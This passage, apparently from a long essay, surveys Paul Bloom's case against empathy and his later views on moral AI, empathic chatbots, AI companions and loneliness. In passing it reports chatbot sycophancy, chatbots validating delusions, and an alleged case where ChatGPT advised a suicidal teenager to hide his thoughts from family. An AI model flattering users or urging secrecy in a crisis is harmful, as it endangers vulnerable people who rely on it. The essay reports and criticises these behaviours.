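Bloom's most serious charge is that empathy can make people cruel. Politicians who want to stir up hatred of a group often talk about one of its victims, because people who feel the victim's pain want someone to suffer for it. He told Social Science Bites that he sees this more and more in politics. An experiment by Anneke Buffone and Michael Poulin (2014) gives his claim some support. They told people about a student who was short of money and competing for a small prize, and let them decide how much painfully hot sauce the student's rival would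 have to taste. People tended to choose more when they had read that the student was distressed, though the rival had done nothing wrong.

### Sheri Summers and the waiting list

The experiment that most clearly supports Bloom's case is by C. Daniel Batson, a psychologist who has spent most of his career showing that empathy makes people unselfish. In *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism*, Batson, Klein and colleagues (1995) played participants an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness. A charity could make her life more comfortable, but she was on a waiting list. (Batson's team had made up the girl and the charity.) The researchers asked some participants to listen objectively and others to imagine how Sheri felt. Everyone could then choose to move her up the list, ahead of children who had waited longer or needed the help more.

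Of the participants who listened objectively, 33 percent moved her up, compared with 73 percent of those who imagined her feelings. In general, even the participants who favored one person agreed that doing so was less fair, so empathy had changed what they did without changing what they thought was right.

A later meta-analysis by William McAuliffe and colleagues (2020) points to a problem with Bloom's use of the study. It found that telling people to imagine someone's feelings doesn't raise their concern much above its usual level, while telling them to be objective lowers it. If so, 73 percent may be close to what people do without instructions, and the experiment is better evidence that detachment makes people fairer, a conclusion Bloom would presumably welcome.

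The other, harder problem for Bloom is that the study seems to show that compassion, which he recommends, can also lead people to play favorites. Batson uses "empathy" to mean feeling sympathetic, tender and compassionate toward someone, which is not the same as sharing their feelings and is closer to what Bloom calls compassion.

Bloom calls his alternative to empathy rational compassion, which means caring about other people's welfare and deciding how to help by reasoning about the consequences. To show that people can care without sharing pain, he relies on work by the neuroscientist Tania Singer and her colleagues. They trained people to share others' suffering and found that watching distressing videos then made them feel worse. Training the same people in compassion, a warm concern for the sufferer, made them feel better again. Bloom thinks a good doctor cares about patients without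 sharing their feelings, because a terrified patient wants someone calm and a doctor who felt every patient's terror would soon burn out.

That answers the worry about exhaustion, but it doesn't remove the bias shown in Batson's study. Removing that bias depends on the "rational" part of rational compassion. Bloom's main argument is that people reason better about whom to help when they aren't also feeling one person's pain.

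### The critics

Bloom first made the argument at length in *Boston Review* in 2014, where a forum of other writers replied. The philosopher Peter Singer broadly agreed with him, but the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen disagreed. Baron-Cohen had argued in *The Science of Evil* (2011) that people do cruel things when their empathy breaks down. Psychopaths, who often understand their victims well but don't feel for them, seem to fit this account. Bloom replies in his own book that lack of empathy is a poor predictor of violence. He cites a meta-analysis by David Vachon and colleagues (2014), who found that differences in empathy accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in aggression.

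A better objection is that without empathy people wouldn't bother to help. The evidence again comes from Batson, in a 1981 experiment where participants watched a woman called Elaine apparently getting electric shocks and could offer to take her place. Some of them were free to leave after seeing only a little of this, which would have spared them the sight of her pain. Among those, 91 percent offered to swap if they believed Elaine was a lot like them, which was meant to increase their empathy, compared with 18 percent if they believed she was different. The difference also illustrates Bloom's complaint, since Elaine appeared to be in just as much pain in both cases.

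Bloom replies that concern alone can provide the motivation. With Matthew Jordan and Dorsa Amir, two graduate students at Yale, he designed a questionnaire that measures emotional empathy separately, because existing scales mix it with kindness and skill at reading people. In *Are Empathy and Concern Psychologically Distinct?* (2016), they found that people with more concern for others behaved more generously. Emotional empathy was either unrelated to generosity or went with less of it. But Bloom told Social Science Bites that the science of measuring empathy is "not strong". The findings are also correlations, so they don't show whether people would have developed that concern without ever sharing anyone's feelings.

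In the same interview he pointed to effective altruists, who try to find out where their time and money will do the most good, even if that means helping strangers they will never see or animals most people don't find cute. He called them an "existence proof" that people can help without an emotional pull toward particular victims. Bloom answered the objection that there aren't many of them by saying that society has made racism disreputable, and that people might learn in the same way to override their preference for those who are nearby or cute.

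Bloom admits that others may not thank effective altruists for helping in a calculating way. He has cited research by George Newman, a colleague at Toronto, as evidence that people prefer a man who sits on the sofa all day to one who helps in this way. Newman's best-known paper on this, written with Daylian Cain in 2014, is mostly about people who personally profit from their good works, so it may apply less to effective altruists than Bloom suggests. Bloom says he himself gets very upset by other people's pain and will do a lot for a friend or a student, but finds it hard to motivate himself to help people starving far away. He describes the book as partly an exercise in self-help.

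The psychologists Daryl Cameron, Michael Inzlicht and William Cunningham disagree with Bloom about what empathy can do. In *Empathy Is Actually a Choice*, a 2015 article for *The New York Times*, they argued that empathy is limited mostly by what people want to feel. Cameron and Keith Payne (2011) had asked people how they felt about either one suffering child or eight. People who expected to be asked for a donation reported less compassion for eight children than for one, but those who expected no request did not. The people expecting a request seem to have held back their feelings because feeling more might cost them money.

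Later work by Cameron, Inzlicht and others suggests that people also avoid empathy because it takes effort. Participants chose repeatedly between describing a person in a photograph and trying to feel what that person felt. On average, they chose empathy only about 35 percent of the time, and they chose it more often if the researchers had told them they were good at it. Jamil Zaki, a psychologist at Stanford, found with Karina Schumann and Carol Dweck (2014) that people who believed empathy was a skill they could develop tried harder when it was difficult, for example by listening longer to someone of another race. For Zaki, this suggests that the sensible response to biased empathy might be to practice it on more people instead of giving up on it.

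This is good evidence that the bias isn't fixed, and it weakens Bloom's claim that empathy can't respond to numbers. But people who can choose where to direct their empathy still have to decide who deserves it. They can't use empathy to decide, because they don't yet feel anything for the people they have been ignoring, so they would have to reason about it, as Bloom says they should. Cameron and Payne's result is also a problem for both sides. People felt more for the eight children when nobody was going to ask them for anything, so their empathy was least biased when it was least likely to help the children. Despite their disagreement, Cameron and Inzlicht later wrote with Bloom about empathy and AI.

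## Moral machines and AI companions, 2018 to 2026

Bloom was writing about the ethics of artificial minds four years before ChatGPT came out. In April 2018 he and Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and podcast host, published *It's Westworld. What's Wrong With Cruelty to Robots?* in *The New York Times*. *Westworld* is a television series about a theme park full of robots that look and act exactly like people. Guests can do what they like to the robots, and some rape, torture and murder them.

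Bloom and Harris thought that a machine could be conscious. If consciousness comes from processing information in a complex enough way, a machine could have it without living tissue. If living tissue is necessary, genetic engineering might supply it. They thought hurting such a machine would be wrong to the degree that it could suffer. They were also uneasy about conscious robot servants, even ones programmed to enjoy the work, because they thought it would be monstrous to breed a race of willing human slaves.

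They expected engineers to build machines that seem conscious long before anyone finds a test for consciousness. They thought people would then treat the machines as persons, whatever the makers said.

Bloom told Vox, in an interview quoted in Kotaku's *So Is It Okay To Kill A Westworld Robot, Or What?*, that he saw nothing wrong with mistreating the robots if they felt nothing. But he and Harris had also given a reason not to do it, taken from the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who thought that people who are cruel to animals become harder toward other people. The two statements are compatible if mistreating a robot harms only the person who does it and the people around him.

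The evidence for that harm is thin. Bloom and Harris acknowledged that research on violent video games has found little effect on real violence, but argued that the experience of hurting a perfect replica is identical to that of hurting a person, not merely similar. Yet the guest would know it was a robot, and Bloom himself has argued in his work on pleasure that what we believe about a thing changes how we experience it.

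### Whose morality?

In *Will AI cure loneliness?* (2025), an episode of the neuroscientist David Eagleman's podcast Inner Cosmos, Bloom said that a month before ChatGPT's release he would have guessed that a machine anyone could just talk to was ten, twenty or thirty years away.

Language models also changed Bloom's mind about language. He had largely accepted Chomsky's argument that grammar is too complex for anyone to learn from the statistics of what they hear, so children must be born with special machinery for it. In May 2024 he said on Conversations with Tyler that language models do learn grammar from statistics, so the argument fails as a matter of logic. He still believes children have some inborn help, but he now thinks researchers have to test for it, for example by training a model on only as much speech as a child hears.

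In late 2023 Bloom wrote about the goal of making AI moral in *The New Yorker*, then discussed it on EconTalk, Russ Roberts's podcast. According to EconTalk's summary, he considers moral AI "not just a meaningless goal but a bad one". One difficulty is that people disagree about right and wrong, so nobody can build a machine to follow "human values" until someone chooses which values those are.

His other objection would hold even if everyone agreed about morality. A machine that always did right would sometimes have to stop its owner from doing wrong, and Bloom sees value in people being free to do stupid or even terrible things. This is persuasive for stupid acts and for acts people disagree about, such as eating meat. It is much less persuasive for terrible acts, since hardly anyone wants a chatbot that will help someone commit a poisoning.

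Bloom's own preferences show how hard it is to choose. When Tyler Cowen asked him whether language models should feel disgust, he said it was the one emotion he would leave out, because it drives hatred of gay people and immigrants. He would rather include anger, pity or gratitude. Cowen had suggested that models with plenty of empathy and no disgust would lean left. Bloom said he wouldn't mind a left-wing model, as long as it wasn't a "woke" one, but plenty of users would. He doesn't want perfect impartiality either. He said people would be repelled by a model that was indifferent between your child and a stranger, which is striking given that he wrote *Against Empathy*.

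In December 2023, the journalist Robert Wright challenged the article in a conversation with Bloom on Nonzero. They also discussed whether AI should aim higher than human values. That might avoid copying our prejudices into machines, but somebody would still have to decide which values count as higher.

### "In praise of empathic AI"

Bloom's best-known paper on AI, *In praise of empathic AI*, appeared in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2024. He wrote it with the philosopher Jason D'Cruz and two psychologists who had opposed him over empathy, Michael Inzlicht and Daryl Cameron. They considered when people benefit from receiving "expressions of empathy", words that seem caring and understanding whether or not there is any feeling behind them. They declined to debate whether a language model can really have empathy.

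Inzlicht and colleagues relied mainly on a 2023 study by John Ayers and colleagues. In that study, licensed health professionals compared ChatGPT's answers with those that verified physicians had given to people describing their symptoms on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum. They rated ChatGPT higher for both the quality of its advice and its bedside manner. However, the raters weren't the patients, and the physicians were writing to strangers online. Inzlicht and colleagues acknowledged that researchers still had to ask the recipients themselves.

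They also said that ChatGPT lacked four human failings. People avoid empathizing with strangers, tire of empathizing, favor their own ethnic or religious group, and treat others unfairly to help someone they feel for. The last example comes from Batson's experiment with Sheri Summers, the girl on the waiting list. ChatGPT did not express less empathy for strangers, kept expressing it over time, and treated different groups alike. When it could favor a person it had expressed sympathy for, it was reluctant and cited fairness.

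These findings came from the authors' own informal testing, using prompts inspired by classic empathy experiments. Such testing is a reasonable way to get ideas but a weak test, because a language model was probably trained on descriptions of those experiments. Bloom made the same point on Conversations with Tyler about other psychological tests, which he said models would pass because they had seen thousands of examples. Equal sympathy in a few trial conversations also doesn't establish that a chatbot treats groups equally when something is at stake.

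The paper is less favorable to empathic AI than its title suggests. Its authors thought it would be dishonest to deploy such AI without telling users what it is. They worried that people used to its tireless sympathy would find their friends' limited sympathy disappointing and end up lonelier. People might also leave comforting others to AI and get worse at it, as drivers who rely on GPS may forget how to find their way. A company could use people's emotional bonds with its chatbot to serve its own interests, or a chatbot could express approval to someone who wanted to exploit a partner.

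Many readers were hostile anyway. "Man, people hated this article," Bloom later said in Big Think's *The psychology of solitude, perversion, and AI companionship*, adding that he had some sympathy for the objections.

### What recipients make of it

Researchers have since filled part of the gap. A 2026 review by Desmond Ong, Amit Goldenberg, Inzlicht and Anat Perry describes an "AI advantage" and an "AI penalty". According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, participants in various studies preferred AI replies to those of physicians, therapists and trained crisis responders, but rated the same replies lower once they learned a machine had written them. The advantage looks solid for short exchanges, but it is weak evidence about what happens over months.

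The psychologist Mark Thornton thinks the advantage has an ordinary explanation. Averaging many people's guesses at the weight of a cow cancels out their errors and gives a better answer than most individuals do. He thinks a model trained on millions of people's attempts at comfort does something similar, averaging out any one person's clumsiness.

The penalty is more contentious. In 2024 Bloom called it a prejudice, found mostly in people closer to his own age than to 18 or 20, and expected it to fade. He also predicted that within not too many years most therapy would be with AI, if regularly talking over one's problems with a chatbot counts as therapy. Recent surveys cited by the association suggest that nearly a quarter of American adults have used AI for emotional support or mental health advice, but that figure doesn't measure what share of such conversations are now with AI.

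Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, thinks people have a good reason to rate empathy lower when it comes from AI. In *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), she proposes that empathy from another person changes what we expect of them. If a friend stays up half the night listening to you, you learn that you are close and the friend will probably be there next time. You learn much less from empathy that is automated or takes little effort. If Bloom is right, the penalty should shrink as people get used to chatbots. On Perry's account, it should persist wherever people want a relationship, though it might well shrink where they only want to feel better that evening.

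Bloom has since moved toward Perry's position. He told Inner Cosmos in 2025 that his friends choose to spend an evening with him, whereas his chatbot answers for the same reason a light comes on when he flips the switch.

A harsher criticism is that chatbots will weaken kindness between people. In *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness*, Shastry, Fernandes and Gray argue that kindness depends on people exchanging empathy. They expect people who need comfort to stop asking their friends for it, because asking is an imposition and friends tend to give unwelcome advice. They also expect the friends to be relieved that they no longer have to provide it.

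This is a prediction, but the part about givers is plausible, since Cameron and Inzlicht had themselves found that people often avoid empathy when they can. Still, that outcome isn't inevitable. In one study the association describes, volunteers on a mental health platform got AI suggestions for improving their messages, and raters often found the results more empathic than messages the volunteers wrote alone. The argument also doesn't apply to people who have nobody to exchange empathy with, who are the people Bloom most wants to help.

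### The use of loneliness

By 2025 Bloom was giving the dangers at least as much space as the benefits. In July he published "A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That's a Problem" in *The New Yorker*. WNYC's *The Value of Loneliness and the Pull of AI* presents the essay as an update of his earlier view that chatbots could help lonely people, but the change is one of emphasis, since the 2024 paper had already warned that artificial sympathy might make loneliness worse.

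Bloom takes the suffering of lonely people seriously. The essay describes loneliness as "a little like a toothache of the soul" and cites a US Surgeon General's report linking it to heart disease, dementia and early death, according to Pereira (2025) in *In the News*. Bloom told Big Think that a reasonable estimate is that one person in five is very lonely. However, he doesn't believe there is a loneliness epidemic. Following the journalist Derek Thompson, he thinks people spend more time alone than they used to, but that there is no clear evidence they feel lonelier.

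Bloom's case for AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship, comfort or romance, is strongest for an eighty-year-old in an institution who has no visitors and perhaps has dementia. Such a person can be hard to talk to, and few families can pay for company, but the person can tell a chatbot the same story for hours. Bloom told Inner Cosmos that it would be "monstrous" to withhold chatbots from people in this position, and compared doing so to banning pets because they aren't rich enough conversation partners.

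For most other people, Bloom thinks loneliness is useful. It makes us look for company and work to keep it, much as hunger makes us look for food. Someone who could never feel lonely might have no reason to make friends or fall in love. Loneliness also gives people who notice that they are boring others and driving them away a reason to change their behavior.

Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its user, removes that correction. Eagleman thought companies would build chatbots that push back, because flattery gets boring. He also thought shy teenagers could use such a chatbot to make their mistakes in private before trying real people. Bloom, who had been an awkward teenager himself, liked the idea of practice but asked what would happen if teenagers found it more fun than talking to people.

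Bloom doubts that users will choose an honest chatbot over a flattering one. He told Social Science Bites that he had instructed ChatGPT to stop praising his work and tell him where he went wrong. It began calling his writing dull and derivative, and he changed the instructions back. This is only one person's experience, but it explains why a technical fix that everyone can already use might not work.

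Bloom compares AI companions to opiates, which doctors give more freely to dying people in pain than to a seventeen-year-old with a sore back. He admits there is no bright line. Age is a poor way to draw one, because he says loneliness is worst among adolescents as well as the very old. Eagleman cited a Stanford study of young people using a companion chatbot, in which 3 percent said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. These are self-reports, but they make it hard to say that a lonely teenager simply needs to try harder. Bloom's argument works better if the line depends on whether a person has anybody to reach out to, since someone who has already tried everyone can't learn much from being lonely.

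Bloom has another objection, which would apply even to a companion that gave excellent criticism. He would be ashamed for either of his grown sons if the son's closest romantic partner were an AI. Eagleman asked what he'd say if the son was happier that way. Bloom conceded that the son might be, at least in the short term, but appealed to the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that gives people wonderful experiences while they lie asleep. Most of what seems to happen in the machine isn't real, and Bloom thinks that matters even if the sleeper can't tell. He acknowledged that this is hard to argue to anyone who doesn't already find it compelling.

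### Smart, with nobody home

Bloom calls these relationships unreal because he thinks chatbots aren't conscious. In a September 2025 interview with Nautilus, *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?*, he said that chatbots are extremely smart and that refusing to call them intelligent is "just wordplay". But he said that they can't feel pain or pleasure, as babies can. In his view, wiping out every chatbot would sadden many users but would not wrong the chatbots, which have no moral status, meaning that they don't count morally for their own sake.

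Bloom may be right that chatbots aren't conscious, but he sounds surer than his earlier arguments allow. In 2018 he and Harris wrote that consciousness was most likely the product of the right software, and that nobody knew how to test for it. He also told Vox that a machine might be fully conscious without seeming so. In 2025 he ruled out consciousness in chatbots because they are algorithms that complete text, but on the 2018 view an algorithm might be conscious.

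The interview followed news of two suicides. The writer Laura Reiley had revealed that her daughter confided in an AI therapist before taking her own life, and the parents of a California teenager were suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his suicide. Bloom thought the replies to Reiley's daughter, which urged her to seek help, were appropriate. He said it was alarming that ChatGPT had reportedly advised the boy to keep his thoughts from his family, and that OpenAI should fix the problem immediately.

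Bloom told Nautilus that people should be asking how AI compares with humans. Self-driving cars will kill some people, he argued, but what matters is whether they kill fewer than human drivers do. Researchers should likewise find out whether people become depressed, delusional or suicidal more often after talking to a chatbot than after talking to a therapist, a mother or a best friend.

That comparison is the right one, but it is difficult to make because people who confide in chatbots may already be more isolated or distressed. It also doesn't settle what a chatbot should do in an emergency. Reiley thought the chatbot should have raised an alarm, and Bloom said he didn't know what the policy should be.

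In *Against Empathy*, Bloom argued that empathy makes people biased. He therefore expects AI therapists, which have no empathy, to be less biased than people, for example against a client with an accent. But empathy is only one source of bias, and a model can also pick up prejudices from the text it learns from.

### Bloom's views in 2026

Bloom repeated the loneliness argument at the TED conference in Vancouver in April 2026. According to TED's *Wonder in a complex world* (2026), he said that AI companions may be able to cure loneliness, but with drawbacks. When he talked to Harris that July on Making Sense's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), he still thought companions would be wonderful for isolated old people but could leave the young "unable to interact with real people".

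Bloom put the case against AI companions in a new way, using the philosopher Rebecca Goldstein's idea that people need to matter to someone. A friend who spends an hour with you gives up something else to do it. Bloom recalled the film *Her*, in which a man in love with an AI discovers that she is talking to thousands of other people and is in love with hundreds of them. Harris suggested that users might stop caring about this. Bloom thought the need to matter was probably built in, but agreed that people could fool themselves into believing an AI had met it.

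Despite his worries about flattery, Bloom also saw benefits in everyday use of AI. He told Making Sense that social media drives people to extremes, whereas AI often has a "normalizing" influence and mostly doesn't indulge conspiracy theories. That may be true of most conversations, but the Association for Psychological Science reports that researchers have documented extreme cases in which chatbots validated delusions.

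Bloom and Harris still expected people to treat lifelike machines as persons. But Bloom added an argument from Matti Wilks, a psychologist who once worked with him, that believing a machine is conscious won't make people kind to it. People know that animals suffer, and they torture and eat them anyway. Harris replied that our concern extends first to whatever is most like us, which would favor an articulate AI over a pig. Bloom mostly agreed, though he thought that intelligence and fluent language wouldn't be enough without a voice and apparent emotion. The disagreement matters for the 2018 article, which relied on viewers' revulsion at the abuse of robots that seem human, because revulsion at filmed cruelty to animals has not closed many slaughterhouses.

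Bloom has said much less about AI catastrophe than about AI companionship. He told Harris that the future of AI was "very, very high variance". It might change little, though both men thought that unlikely. It might cure Alzheimer's and end scarcity, or it might take everyone's jobs and bring civil unrest and war, or even kill everyone. He gave no probabilities. With Wright, who is more alarmed, he has tended to take the skeptical side. They discussed whether AI had really made much difference in *The AI Apocalypse Cometh?* (Wright, 2026), and Bloom used a literary parable to push back against Wright's fears again in *Is AI a Form of Life?*

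Bloom said on Inner Cosmos in September 2025 that no legislation would limit people's use of chatbots, because people want them too much. He imagined the government allowing a successful man with plenty of friends half an hour a day, and more only with a doctor's prescription. Less than a year later, legislators had introduced, but not passed, a bill to give parents control over how children and teenagers use chatbots. The bill would not restrict adults' use.
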